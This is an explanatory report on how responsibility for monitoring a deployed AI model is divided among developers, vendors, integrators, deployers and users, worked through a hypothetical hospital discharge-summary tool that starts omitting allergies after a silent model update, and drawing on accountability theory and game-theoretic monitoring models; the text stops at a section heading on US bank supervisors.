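# Who is responsible for a deployed AI model when several organizations share it

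## Who is involved once a model is in use, and what has to be watched

An AI model is deployed once people rely on it for real work. Few of the organizations that rely on a model built the whole system themselves. They rent access over the internet from the company that trained the model or from a cloud company, and they often use the model only through a product built by another firm. Someone has to check that the model keeps working, step in when it does not, and answer for its effects on people. When several organizations share a model, each can assume that another is doing this. People in law, management and AI governance disagree about who should do it.

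Checking a model once it is in use is usually called post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any measurement of a system as monitoring once the system is in at least partial operation. A wider definition, which is more useful for discussing responsibility, also includes acting on the results. The stakes are highest for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because many unrelated products can depend on one such model.

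### The roles, and a hospital as the example

Suppose a hospital uses software that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened during the stay and what to do now. The software sends the notes from the stay to a language model, the model returns a draft, and a doctor edits and signs it. Five roles are involved.

| Role | What it does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
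| Developer | Trains the model and controls its versions and its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that fix how it behaves) | An AI company |
| Vendor | Sells or hosts access to the model, or to a product built on it | A cloud company |
| Integrator | Builds the model into a particular product or workflow | A health-software firm |
| Deployer | Puts the finished system to work under its own authority | The hospital |
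| User | Works with the system or acts on its output | The clinicians |

The patient holds none of these roles and bears most of the risk.

One night the developer replaces the model with a newer version. Most summaries improve, but some now leave out the patient's drug allergies. Nobody at the hospital has changed anything, and a summary that omits allergies can look just like one for a patient who has none.

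The hospital in the example is hypothetical, but similar products are already in use. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three tools that summarize patient records: one from the record-system company Epic, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. It also cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians marked 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record does not support. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from a consultation. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Neither paper traces an omission to a model update, but they show that the kind of error in the example is common.

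One organization can hold several roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot, so it is a developer, vendor and deployer. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) built a discharge-summary tool and piloted it at Stanford Health Care, so one institution was both integrator and deployer. An integrator that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) also takes on part of the developer's role. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) distinguishes systems that an organization builds in-house, systems that call another organization's model over the internet, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer. A hospital could run all three and have a different role in each.

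### How far real supply chains reach

A deployed model can easily involve five or more parties. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains the language model, the app maker fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the fine-tuning data. That makes four contributors, not counting any that provide computing power.

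Hopkins and colleagues treat such a chain as a directed graph. Each point is a model or a dataset, and each arrow runs from a component to whatever someone built out of it. An organization normally knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but seldom the whole graph. It also can't work backwards from the finished product to find which component caused a problem, because fine-tuning blends their contributions. The parties are often strangers to one another too. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who takes part in these chains, describes many of them as interdependent and anonymous.

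The largest map so far is in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026). They started with 36 model providers, collected more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or partners with whom. The map covers about 9,700 organizations, or 4,520 without those that appear only once or twice. Counting only supply relationships, 852 organizations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 are within two steps downstream of Anthropic. OpenAI has only 311 direct supply ties, upstream and downstream together, so at least 541 of the 852 must be connected to it through an intermediary. In one recorded path, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

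These counts could be too high or too low. A firm two steps from OpenAI may buy something from Microsoft that contains no OpenAI model, which inflates the figure. But the map also omits private contracts, relies mostly on English-language sources, and is less complete further from the big model providers, where a hospital would be. It doesn't give a typical chain length, but it does show that intermediaries are normal around the large developers.

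### Why a model that worked at launch can fail later

A deployed model can get worse in several ways even when no one at the deployer changes it, whereas other software mostly keeps working as it did if nobody changes it.

Drift is a change in a model's inputs or surroundings that makes its outputs less reliable while the model itself stays the same. A standard example is a model that predicts sepsis, which is expected to become less accurate as a hospital's patients come to differ from those in its training data. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this account does not fully apply to general language models, because they were never trained to match one hospital's population. Their performance varies instead with the wording of the prompt, the age of their medical knowledge and the workflow around them. The researchers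 imagine a hospital in which three different summarizing tools each occasionally omit information. No pattern is visible in any single tool, but the pooled reports show that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. In this example, a new note-taking template that made records longer could be enough to cause the errors.

In a version change, the model itself changes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) stress in *Test Before You Deploy* that a provider can alter a hosted model without changing the address that customers' software calls. They cite Anthropic's own account of three bugs in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model, and an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in three months of 2023. They call this "behavioral drift". It helps to separate this from ordinary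 drift, because a hospital can find a new template by checking its own wards, while the cause of a version change lies with a company it may have no contract with. In the paper's own small trial of 25 prompts, run by hand, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. The cause could have been a silent update or the randomness that these models always have.

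Even an update that everyone would call an improvement can do harm in places. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study what they call negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is a conditional probability:

NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 summaries right. The new one corrects 80 of the 100 bad summaries but gets 40 of the good ones wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, so the developer can truthfully say the model has improved. But the negative flip rate is 40 in 900, about 4.4%, and if those 40 summaries are for the patients with allergies, the hospital is worse off. Sheng and Lu found this pattern in five real updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. In one programming test,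 the older versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The models were small and the tasks were not clinical, so the rates will not transfer to a hospital, but the same calculation applies. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models as judges of search results, rejects the common practice of switching to a newer model on the assumption that nothing else will change, but finds that minor updates within a generation can be more stable.

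*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the standard advice, which is to pin the model version where the vendor allows it and rerun tests after every update. Pinning works only while the vendor still offers the old version. After that, the hospital is exposed to what Hopkins and colleagues call dispersed control, an upstream change that nothing done downstream can fully reverse.

People's behavior changes as well. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-drafted summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The worry was automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output. A tool that was safe while doctors read every line may become unsafe once they skim, even if the model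 and its inputs stay the same. Similarly, if the hospital starts turning the summaries into instructions for patients, it is relying on the model for a job that nobody tested at launch.

### The work that remains after launch

Somebody has to monitor how the system behaves. Rao and colleagues divide this monitoring into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether the infrastructure keeps working, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and broad social effects. The missing allergies belong to the first category and the doctors' skimming to the third.

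Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page marks them. Hospitals and vendors often use a second model, called an automated judge, to check the first. Fox and colleagues gave such judges pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed, and measured how often the judges scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one. Fox and colleagues also built two versions of a checker that lists the facts of the consultation and then checks each against the note. This worked better, but the more sensitive version still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on old summaries written by clinicians, so that it learned which facts doctors tend to include. It costs between 3 and 13 cents a summary, so cost is a poor reason not to check. Relying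 on users to complain is weaker still. In the Stanford pilot, TechTarget reported, the tool produced 1,274 daily summaries and physicians gave safety feedback on 100, noting omissions in a quarter of those.

Someone then has to work out what caused a reported problem. Three complaints about missing allergies might stem from a new model version, longer notes, a prompt that the software firm reworded, or a screen that no longer displays one field. The evidence is spread across different companies' logs. Kellogg and colleagues advise hospital leaders to settle who is accountable for diagnosing the root cause, since detecting a decline does not fix it.

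The decision that follows goes better if someone has set the standard in advance. Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down what the model must never get wrong, keep a set of test cases for each kind of risk, and block any update that fails them. The hospital's rule might be that no summary may omit a recorded allergy, with each update tested on a few hundred old cases. This works only if the hospital or its software firm has the power to refuse an update.

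To fix the problem, the developer can restore the earlier version, the software firm can bypass the model by copying the allergy list straight from the patient's record, or the hospital can switch the assistant off. Brown adds that deployers need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. Switching the assistant off gets harder with time because, as Kellogg and colleagues warn, staff who rely on a tool lose practice at working without it.

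Someone must also tell the family doctors and nursing homes that have already received faulty summaries, and correct those summaries. Other hospitals with the same product probably have the same fault and must be told too, but only the vendor or the software firm knows which hospitals they are.

Last, someone has to retire the system, which means cutting off access, moving its users to something else, keeping records that a later inquiry would need, and making sure no other software still depends on it. If the developer has published the model's weights, full retirement is impossible because nobody can recall the copies.

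### Four meanings of "ownership"

Ask who owns the hospital's assistant and there are at least four honest answers, because the word covers four different things.

Legal title means property rights in the weights, the software and the data. The developer usually keeps title to the weights, and the hospital holds a licence. Title tends to give its holder control over versions, but not knowledge of what happens on the wards.

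Monitoring can be transferred from one group to another. For example, the hospital might give it to its own data team or buy it from the software firm.

The duty to answer for results means explaining to a board, a regulator or a patient what went wrong and making sure it is fixed. A chief medical officer who has this duty keeps it even after delegating the checking to someone else.

Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm. A contract may assign it in advance, or a court may assign it years later, and it can fall on a company that was never tasked with monitoring the model. Brown also treats responsibility and legal liability as separate things to attribute.

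In the example, the AI company holds legal title, the hospital's data team does the monitoring, the chief medical officer answers for the results, and a court might order the software firm to pay. Each could plausibly say that the assistant belongs to someone else. The same problem came up at NIST's 2025 workshops, which had more than 250 participants. The experts and officials there asked who should monitor and who must remedy incidents, and one of them asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list these as open questions. Some proposals call for a named owner, an identified person or office answerable for monitoring one deployment and acting on the results. These proposals concern the duty to answer, so they don't transfer legal title and need not change who pays.

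## The problem of many hands

Several parties contributed to the missing allergies in the hospital example. The developer released the new version, the software firm passed on its output, the hospital kept using the product, and doctors signed the drafts. Political theorists call the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for such an outcome the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, and Thompson argued that both responses distort what responsibility means. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extends the argument to other large organizations, such as the companies behind the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

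### Two criteria and the excuses people offer

Thompson starts from the two criteria ordinarily used to hold an individual responsible. The causal criterion is that something the person did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and the volitional criterion is that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Under the usual causal test, a person's conduct is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test can show that the conduct was one cause among many, but not that it was the main one. Singling out one person also requires judging what that person was supposed to do. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, it can be fair to call that neglect one of the most important causes. Similarly, a chief medical officer who never touched the model could be a major cause of the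 missing allergies if checking was part of the job. If checking was nobody's job, it is much harder to single anyone out.

People often deny that they meet the causal criterion by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In organizations this is often true, because people are replaceable. But if the excuse clears one person, it also clears every possible replacement, leaving no one responsible for something that somebody did. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the spill", but particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the hospital, describing the problem as "nobody ran the old test cases on the new version" rather than "unsafe AI" makes it easier to identify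 the few people who could have run them.

Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee the exact error does not excuse them if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely. The software firm may have had no reason to expect missing allergies in particular, but it should know that providers change hosted models and that updates can break things that used to work.

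People who say they were compelled usually mean that all their options were bad. Thompson uses Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still makes a choice. Having few options changes what someone is responsible for, but it doesn't remove their responsibility. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model version, the hospital can't be blamed for failing to keep it, but it could still have checked allergies by hand or paused the tool.

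### Why it fails to blame only individuals or only the organization

Applied with care, these criteria show that more people are responsible than the excuses suggest. But Thompson finds that even after an investigator has given each person a fair share of blame, the harm can be far larger than the sum of their faults. One analyst skipped a check, one doctor skimmed a page, and a patient died of an allergic reaction. It would be unfair to punish the analyst and the doctor as if each had caused the whole death. The familiar alternative, in which a leader publicly "takes responsibility" but suffers no consequence, does little for anyone.

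Blaming only the organization creates a different problem, because it treats all the members as equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. People within the organization also end up bearing the penalty and carrying out the reforms, so the question of individual responsibility remains. Thompson does not object to fining companies, but he thinks fines alone are not enough. He argues that incentives work best when they are aimed at things people could reasonably see as their own responsibility, and he proposes designating overseers before anything goes wrong.

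### Why computing makes the problem worse

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability and named the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her argument for machine learning.

In software, the problem of many hands arises at four levels. No one person in a company is responsible for all the decisions behind a program. Separate teams write separate parts, often using code from outside. The program also depends on other programs and on hardware. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists two software errors, a failed switch, and fewer safety features than on earlier models, so the causes spanned several of these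 levels.

Machine learning adds people at every stage. Some define the task, some choose the data, some train many candidate models and pick one, and some monitor it in use. A firm that builds on someone else's model is using a component that many people have already shaped. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through these stages as a solvable technical problem. Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning blends contributions so that they can't be separated, which gives reason to doubt that tracing is always possible.

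Two of Nissenbaum's other three barriers to accountability are excuses. The first is bugs, which programmers have long treated as a natural hazard. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because some error is built into it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its makers can attribute any single missed cancer to the expected 6%, and if accuracy later drops because the patients have changed, they can call that a "bug" too. A hospital could dismiss an allergy missing from a summary in the same way, and it might be right if this happened once but wrong if it happened in a hundred summaries. The second excuse is to blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim full property rights in their products but disclaim liability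 for the harm those products do, which led Nissenbaum to favor strict liability.

### Voids and fragments

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees distinguish two things that "nobody is responsible" can mean. A responsibility void is an outcome that several people bring about together and for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when several people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

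Their conditions for responsibility are close to Thompson's. The person must be capable of acting intentionally, must have made a causal contribution, and must have had a reasonable alternative that would have made that contribution less likely. A person can be responsible without having had full control. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they miss each other because each picks a different one of two equally likely places. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting, which leaves a harmless void.

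Voids can also arise when everyone acts on a justified but false belief. Braham and van Hees call these epistemic voids. They write about individual people, but the idea also applies to the hospital if we treat each organization as a single agent. The table shows how the same missing allergy could result from a void or from fragmented responsibility.

| Party | Void: a justified but false belief | Fragmentation: what the party did | Feature it is responsible for |
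|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its medical tests, which outside experts approved, cover omissions | Skipped the medical tests | The fault exists |
| Cloud company | The developer warns product makers directly, as it always has | Did not forward the release notes | The change came without warning |
| Software firm | Its contract guarantees a fixed model version | Ignored a failed test | The faulty version reached the wards |
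| Hospital | The software firm retests after every change, as the firm certified | Cancelled its monthly sample check | The fault lasted for weeks |
| Doctor | The allergy field is a direct copy of the record, as the training course taught | Signed the draft unread | This patient's summary was wrong |

The void exists only if all five beliefs are justified. If the hospital had good reason to doubt the software firm's certificate, Thompson's test for negligent ignorance applies and there is no void. Braham and van Hees had earlier argued that epistemic voids need rather peculiar conditions and are unlikely in committees, but they now find that argument unconvincing outside committees. Such voids seem more likely in a chain of companies that rely on one another's assurances than in a committee.

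Braham and van Hees prove that if an institution's decision procedure never produces a void and never fragments responsibility, it must have a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. Without a dictator, some combination of choices and beliefs leads to a void or to fragmentation, though many combinations may lead to neither. The proof also relies on the demanding assumption that almost any feature of an outcome can count as morally relevant.

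No party in the hospital example is a dictator. The developer can restore the old version but can't make doctors read the drafts, and the hospital can switch the assistant off but can't repair the model. Any arrangement that guarantees someone is always responsible will therefore sometimes split responsibility. Braham and van Hees recommend accepting this, because a void, in which no one is responsible, gives no one a reason to prevent the next harm. But split responsibility is opaque. Anyone seeking compensation has to argue about how much responsibility to assign to the unannounced change and how much to the unread draft, and every party has a motive to dispute the answer.

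### When the hands belong to different organizations

Unlike officials in one government department or managers in one company, the five parties in the hospital example have no common superior who can demand the facts and reassign the work.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that supply chains change the problem of many hands because the parties depend on one another without having decided to work together, and usually no one controls the whole chain. A large provider has many customers and depends little on any one of them, while a customer may depend on that provider for its whole product. Providers can therefore offer standard contracts in which they reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim responsibility for what happens when others use it.

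If a provider's model is biased or error-prone, every product built on it inherits the problem, and the firms downstream may not know until they see odd behavior.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party can't see who else is involved. The hospital may be able to see only as far as the software firm and the cloud company that the firm uses. The developer, at the other end, may not know that any hospital is involved.

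Judging a model's risks requires information about how it was made, which developers have, and about what people are using it for, which deployers have. Even a customer that once obtained good information about a model may be unable to see or reassess later updates. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single party knows enough about both the model's development and its use, or controls enough of both, to assess the risk reliably. They base this conclusion on how cloud services and contracts work, and did not measure how much real companies can see of either.

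The horizon makes Thompson's excuses more likely to be true. The hospital really didn't know about the new version and had no power to stop it. But under his test, ignorance is no excuse if a party should have expected this kind of error, and a hospital can expect updates without seeing them. It can fairly be held responsible for not asking for notice, or for not testing the product regularly in case no notice came. Each company can extend its horizon a little. Cobbe and colleagues mention tracking how data flows between companies, and having providers ask customers who they are and what they want the model for, as financial firms do. Checks on customers reveal only a step or two of the chain, though.

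### What engineers regard as their job

Working habits can narrow people's attention even when they are able to see more. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, four university researchers, and seven open-source contributors. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to see addressing it as the job of someone else, almost always outside their own team.

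Widder and Nafus trace this largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. An engineer can work on one part without knowing how the others work inside. Modularity is a sensible way to build large programs, but it also leads people to treat anything outside their part as somebody else's concern.

The participants' views of who was responsible depended on their own role in development. One researcher, who had developed a general method for tuning models, saw no danger in it beyond the ways anyone can abuse machine learning. Another participant compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe, which a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and expected whoever used the demos next to deal with bias, saying "the final responsibility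 lies at the client's side". But people close to the client also looked to others to take responsibility. A technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality products for the defense industry was relieved that program managers dealt with the customers, and was uneasy about the Facebook-owned platform the products ran on.

Work that didn't belong to anyone's module tended to have low status. One participant spent no time on responsible AI because no one had assigned time for it. Some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors. A participant who knew all the current clients expected to lose track of them once the number grew to 10,000. Monitoring a deployed model is at risk of neglect for the same reasons, since much of it consists of tracing problems from one company's part of the system into another's.

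Some of the people interviewed also looked beyond their own part. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported how the customer was using its software. A team building a body scanner tried it on themselves and talked about how it felt. Another team removed components that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a tool for identifying people. One engineer saw in the training videos for a project to track garment workers that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She was glad when her team gave the project low priority and the client went away. Some participants wanted their employers to tell them where their software ended up.

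This was a small study of what people said about their work. All but one of the participants identified as men, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. But it is typical of the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and the work had become more routine, but many still lacked training and organizational support. So there is good reason to believe that engineers define their work narrowly, but little evidence on how many failures go unnoticed as a result.

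### Why more potential monitors can mean less monitoring

Checking can fail even if every party sees the risk and cares about it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analyzed a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit a whole group, but each member would prefer that someone else volunteer. Diekmann linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described in 1968, in which people are slower to help when others are present.

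Suppose n parties share a deployed model. Each gains b if at least one of them monitors it, and each party that monitors pays c, which is less than b. For example, catching a fault early might be worth $100,000 to each party, and monitoring might cost $20,000, so c/b = 0.2. The parties decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

If everyone else monitors, a party does better by saving the money. If no one else does, it does better by monitoring. No choice is best in every case, so if all the parties behave alike, each must monitor with some probability between 0 and 1. Let q be the probability that a given party does not monitor. A party that monitors gets b − c for certain. A party that doesn't monitor gets b unless all n − 1 others also fail to monitor, which happens with probability q^(n−1):

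Payoff from monitoring = b − c

Payoff from not monitoring = b(1 − q^(n−1))

In equilibrium the two must be equal. If one were higher, every party would choose it for certain, and then each would want to switch. Setting them equal gives

q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody monitors if all n parties fail to, which has probability q^n:

Pr(nobody monitors) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table gives the results for c/b = 0.2. A party on its own always monitors, because b is greater than c. For comparison, the last column shows a group of checkers who all do their job regardless of the others, each with an independent 20% chance of missing the fault.

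| Number of parties | Chance that a given party monitors | Chance that nobody monitors | Chance that every independent checker misses the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 41.5% | 11.7% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 0.00001% |

Adding parties to the volunteer's dilemma makes it more likely that no one monitors, because each party cuts back by more than the newcomers make up for, whereas adding independent checkers makes a miss much less likely. The chance that no one monitors levels off and never exceeds c/b, here 20%. In equilibrium, each party can expect b − c, the same as if it always did the monitoring itself, so it gains nothing from the others.

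*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* proposes increasing the damage from failure to make volunteering more likely. If b doubles in the example, c/b falls to 0.1 and the chance that all four parties fail to monitor falls from 11.7% to 4.6%.

The exact percentages are not forecasts for real deployments, because the model assumes that all the parties have the same stakes and costs, that any of them could do the job equally well, and that they have no agreement. In the hospital example, the stakes differ widely, since the hospital has injured patients and the cloud company has one unhappy customer among thousands. The tasks differ too, because the hospital can see the omissions and the developer can see the version change. In laboratory experiments, people also volunteer more often than the theory predicts, and larger groups do not always do worse. *Let George Do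 It*, another paper on the game, points out that examples of large groups overcoming the problem are easy to find.

The parties most need to agree on who will monitor. The same game has other equilibria in which exactly one party monitors for certain and the rest do not. No one then has a reason to change, because the monitor would be worse off if it stopped, and the others would spend effort for no benefit if they joined in. Any way of choosing the monitor will do. The danger is greatest when the parties have never discussed who will monitor, or when each believes the question is settled but has a different party in mind.

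Having several parties check also doesn't guarantee the small numbers in the last column, which hold only if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, automated judges did little better than chance at noticing omissions. If the hospital and the software firm both rely on such judges, they will probably miss omissions in many of the same summaries. A different kind of check, such as comparing each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record, would add more protection than a second judge.

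## Should the developer or the deploying organization be responsible?

The simplest way to settle who will monitor a deployed model is to make one organization responsible. In the volunteer's dilemma, it doesn't matter which party volunteers, but real organizations have different powers. People therefore disagree about whether the developer or the deployer should be responsible.

### Why the developer

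A developer can compare how its model behaves for many customers, and some faults are too rare for one customer to notice. Suppose an update doubles the share of patient summaries that omit an allergy, from 1% to 2%. A hospital that checks 100 summaries a month would expect to find one omission a month before the update and two afterwards. But it would find two or more in about a quarter of months before the update, and one or none in about 40% of months after it, so it could conclude very little from its own results. If 200 such hospitals pooled their checks, they would expect 200 omissions a month among 20,000 summaries before the update and 400 afterwards. Chance typically moves the count of 200 by only about 14 in either direction, so the doubling would be obvious.

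The health-software firm could pool results from its own hospital customers, but only the developer could add results from every other product that uses the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar argument from the Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The review argues that when firms share models and cloud services, one change can affect many of them at once, and the effects may not be visible within any single firm until harm has spread across the industry.

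Developers also create risks that their customers can't detect. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a bank or other regulated firm may not know about the risks in the AI it uses. Suppliers withhold what they know, mostly for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realize it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' choices combine, so it appears only once the system is in use. Secrecy is a good reason to hold the developer responsible, because the developer knows something and hasn't passed it on. The other two are weaker reasons, because the developer doesn't know about the risk either.

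A developer can also do more about a fault once someone has found it. If the developer keeps the model's weights private, only it can retrain the model or restore an earlier version for everyone. One correction by OpenAI could save hundreds of downstream organizations from each finding and working around the same fault.

Regulators could in principle collect reports from every bank and look for patterns, but Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise. They suggest that only the staff of the major AI providers may have it, and that regulation might therefore require those companies to do the analysis.

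Reed and colleagues supply many of the arguments for developer responsibility but don't hold that view. They think putting the whole burden on any one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models, funded their research.

In *'AI is a living organism'*, Dyrda (2026) talks to two chief medical information officers, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians, about what vendors owe health systems after launch. If AI does resemble a living organism, the product will keep changing, so the vendor's job continues after it hands over a working version. But a hospital's vendor may be a software firm that rents the model from its developer, in which case it can pass on only the warnings it receives.

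### What developers disclose about monitoring

If developers are to be responsible for monitoring, it matters how much they already do. Most of the public evidence is indirect because it consists of what companies choose to reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Seven of the indicators concern post-deployment monitoring, and developers met 43% of these on average. IBM met all seven, OpenAI five, Anthropic and Amazon four each, Google three and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

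The seven indicators are mostly about how outsiders report problems and what the company tells the public about them. They cover:

- rewards for people who find flaws
- a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities
- a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers
- reporting of security incidents
- reporting of misuse
- work with governments after launch
- a way for users to give feedback, with a summary of what they said

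None of them covers whether a developer checks a new version for errors on cases the old one got right, or whether it warns customers about any it finds. So the hospital couldn't tell from IBM's perfect score whether anyone is looking for missing allergies. A zero doesn't prove neglect either, because a company could monitor its model closely and publish nothing about it.

All 13 developers in the index publish rules on what people may use their models for. But the average score was only 25% for information about how people actually use the models and 29% for information about their effects, and no company gave detailed figures on the amount of use. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, said that deployers don't give them key information about how much the model is used and for what. Wan and colleagues give credit to a developer that admits it lacks information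 and identifies who has it, so a high score on usage doesn't mean that the developer knows much about usage. This is a problem for the argument from pooled data, because a developer may not have its customers' results even though it is the only organization that supplies them all.

All 13 companies publish a log of changes, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no protocol for numbering versions and retiring old ones. A hospital that depends on one of those six can read that the model has changed without knowing how long it can keep using the version it tested. Five of the 13 publish the weights of their main model, so others can run their own copies. The developer can release a better version but can't make them install it.

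These scores describe models that were current in May 2025, and companies may have changed their practices since. The average across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but 55 of the indicators were new and some had become stricter, so the fall doesn't simply measure growing secrecy. Ten more companies did not take part, and one of them explained that it does not view itself as an AI developer. If the law made developers responsible, more companies would have a reason to say the same.

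### Why the deployer

The same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, and the deployer chooses the job. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, says in a framework for its examiners that a simple rule-based program with the authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A developer can make a model more accurate, but it doesn't decide whether the output is a note for a colleague or an instruction that a patient will follow at home.

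The deployer also knows the setting. A developer can document known biases in its training data, but Reed and colleagues point out that it probably can't predict how the risks differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one using it in London. In the hospital example, the developer could know that its new version writes shorter summaries, but the hospital knows that the nearby nursing home relies on the summary as its only record of allergies.

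People who suffer harm usually deal with the deployer. A hospital patient, for example, knows the name of the hospital but has probably never heard of the software firm. The hospital already owes the patient proper care, whatever tools it uses, and an inspector can visit it.

Finally, the deployer can stop using the system, either entirely or only for certain tasks. The hospital could turn off the assistant for discharge summaries tonight and keep it for appointment letters. If the developer withdraws the version, every customer loses it, including those for whom it works well.

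Regulators have tended to accept these arguments. According to Reed and colleagues, a regulator has to treat the regulated firm as primarily responsible because the firm governs the service in which the AI acts on its behalf, even though it can't control everything the AI does. To show why regulators take this position, they describe a Dutch case in which the tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. Many suffered serious and lasting damage. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense, holding that an organization is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

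The decision ruled out the tax authority's excuse that the model was to blame, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet. It is less useful for deciding whether a deployer or an outside developer is responsible, because the tax authority was not blaming a supplier for changing the model without warning.

Supporters of deployer responsibility can also compare AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves to reach a goal, to employees. A bank is responsible for what its staff do at work even though it can't read their minds, so it could be responsible for an AI agent in the same way. Reed and colleagues see a weakness in the comparison because agents are less predictable than employees, and an agent from an outside company may take risks that the bank would not. They still come close to supporting deployer responsibility. They propose judging an AI system by whether it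 performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation, and they would have firms accept the risk of a rogue agent much as they accept the risk of a rogue employee.

### How US bank supervisors apply the deployer view

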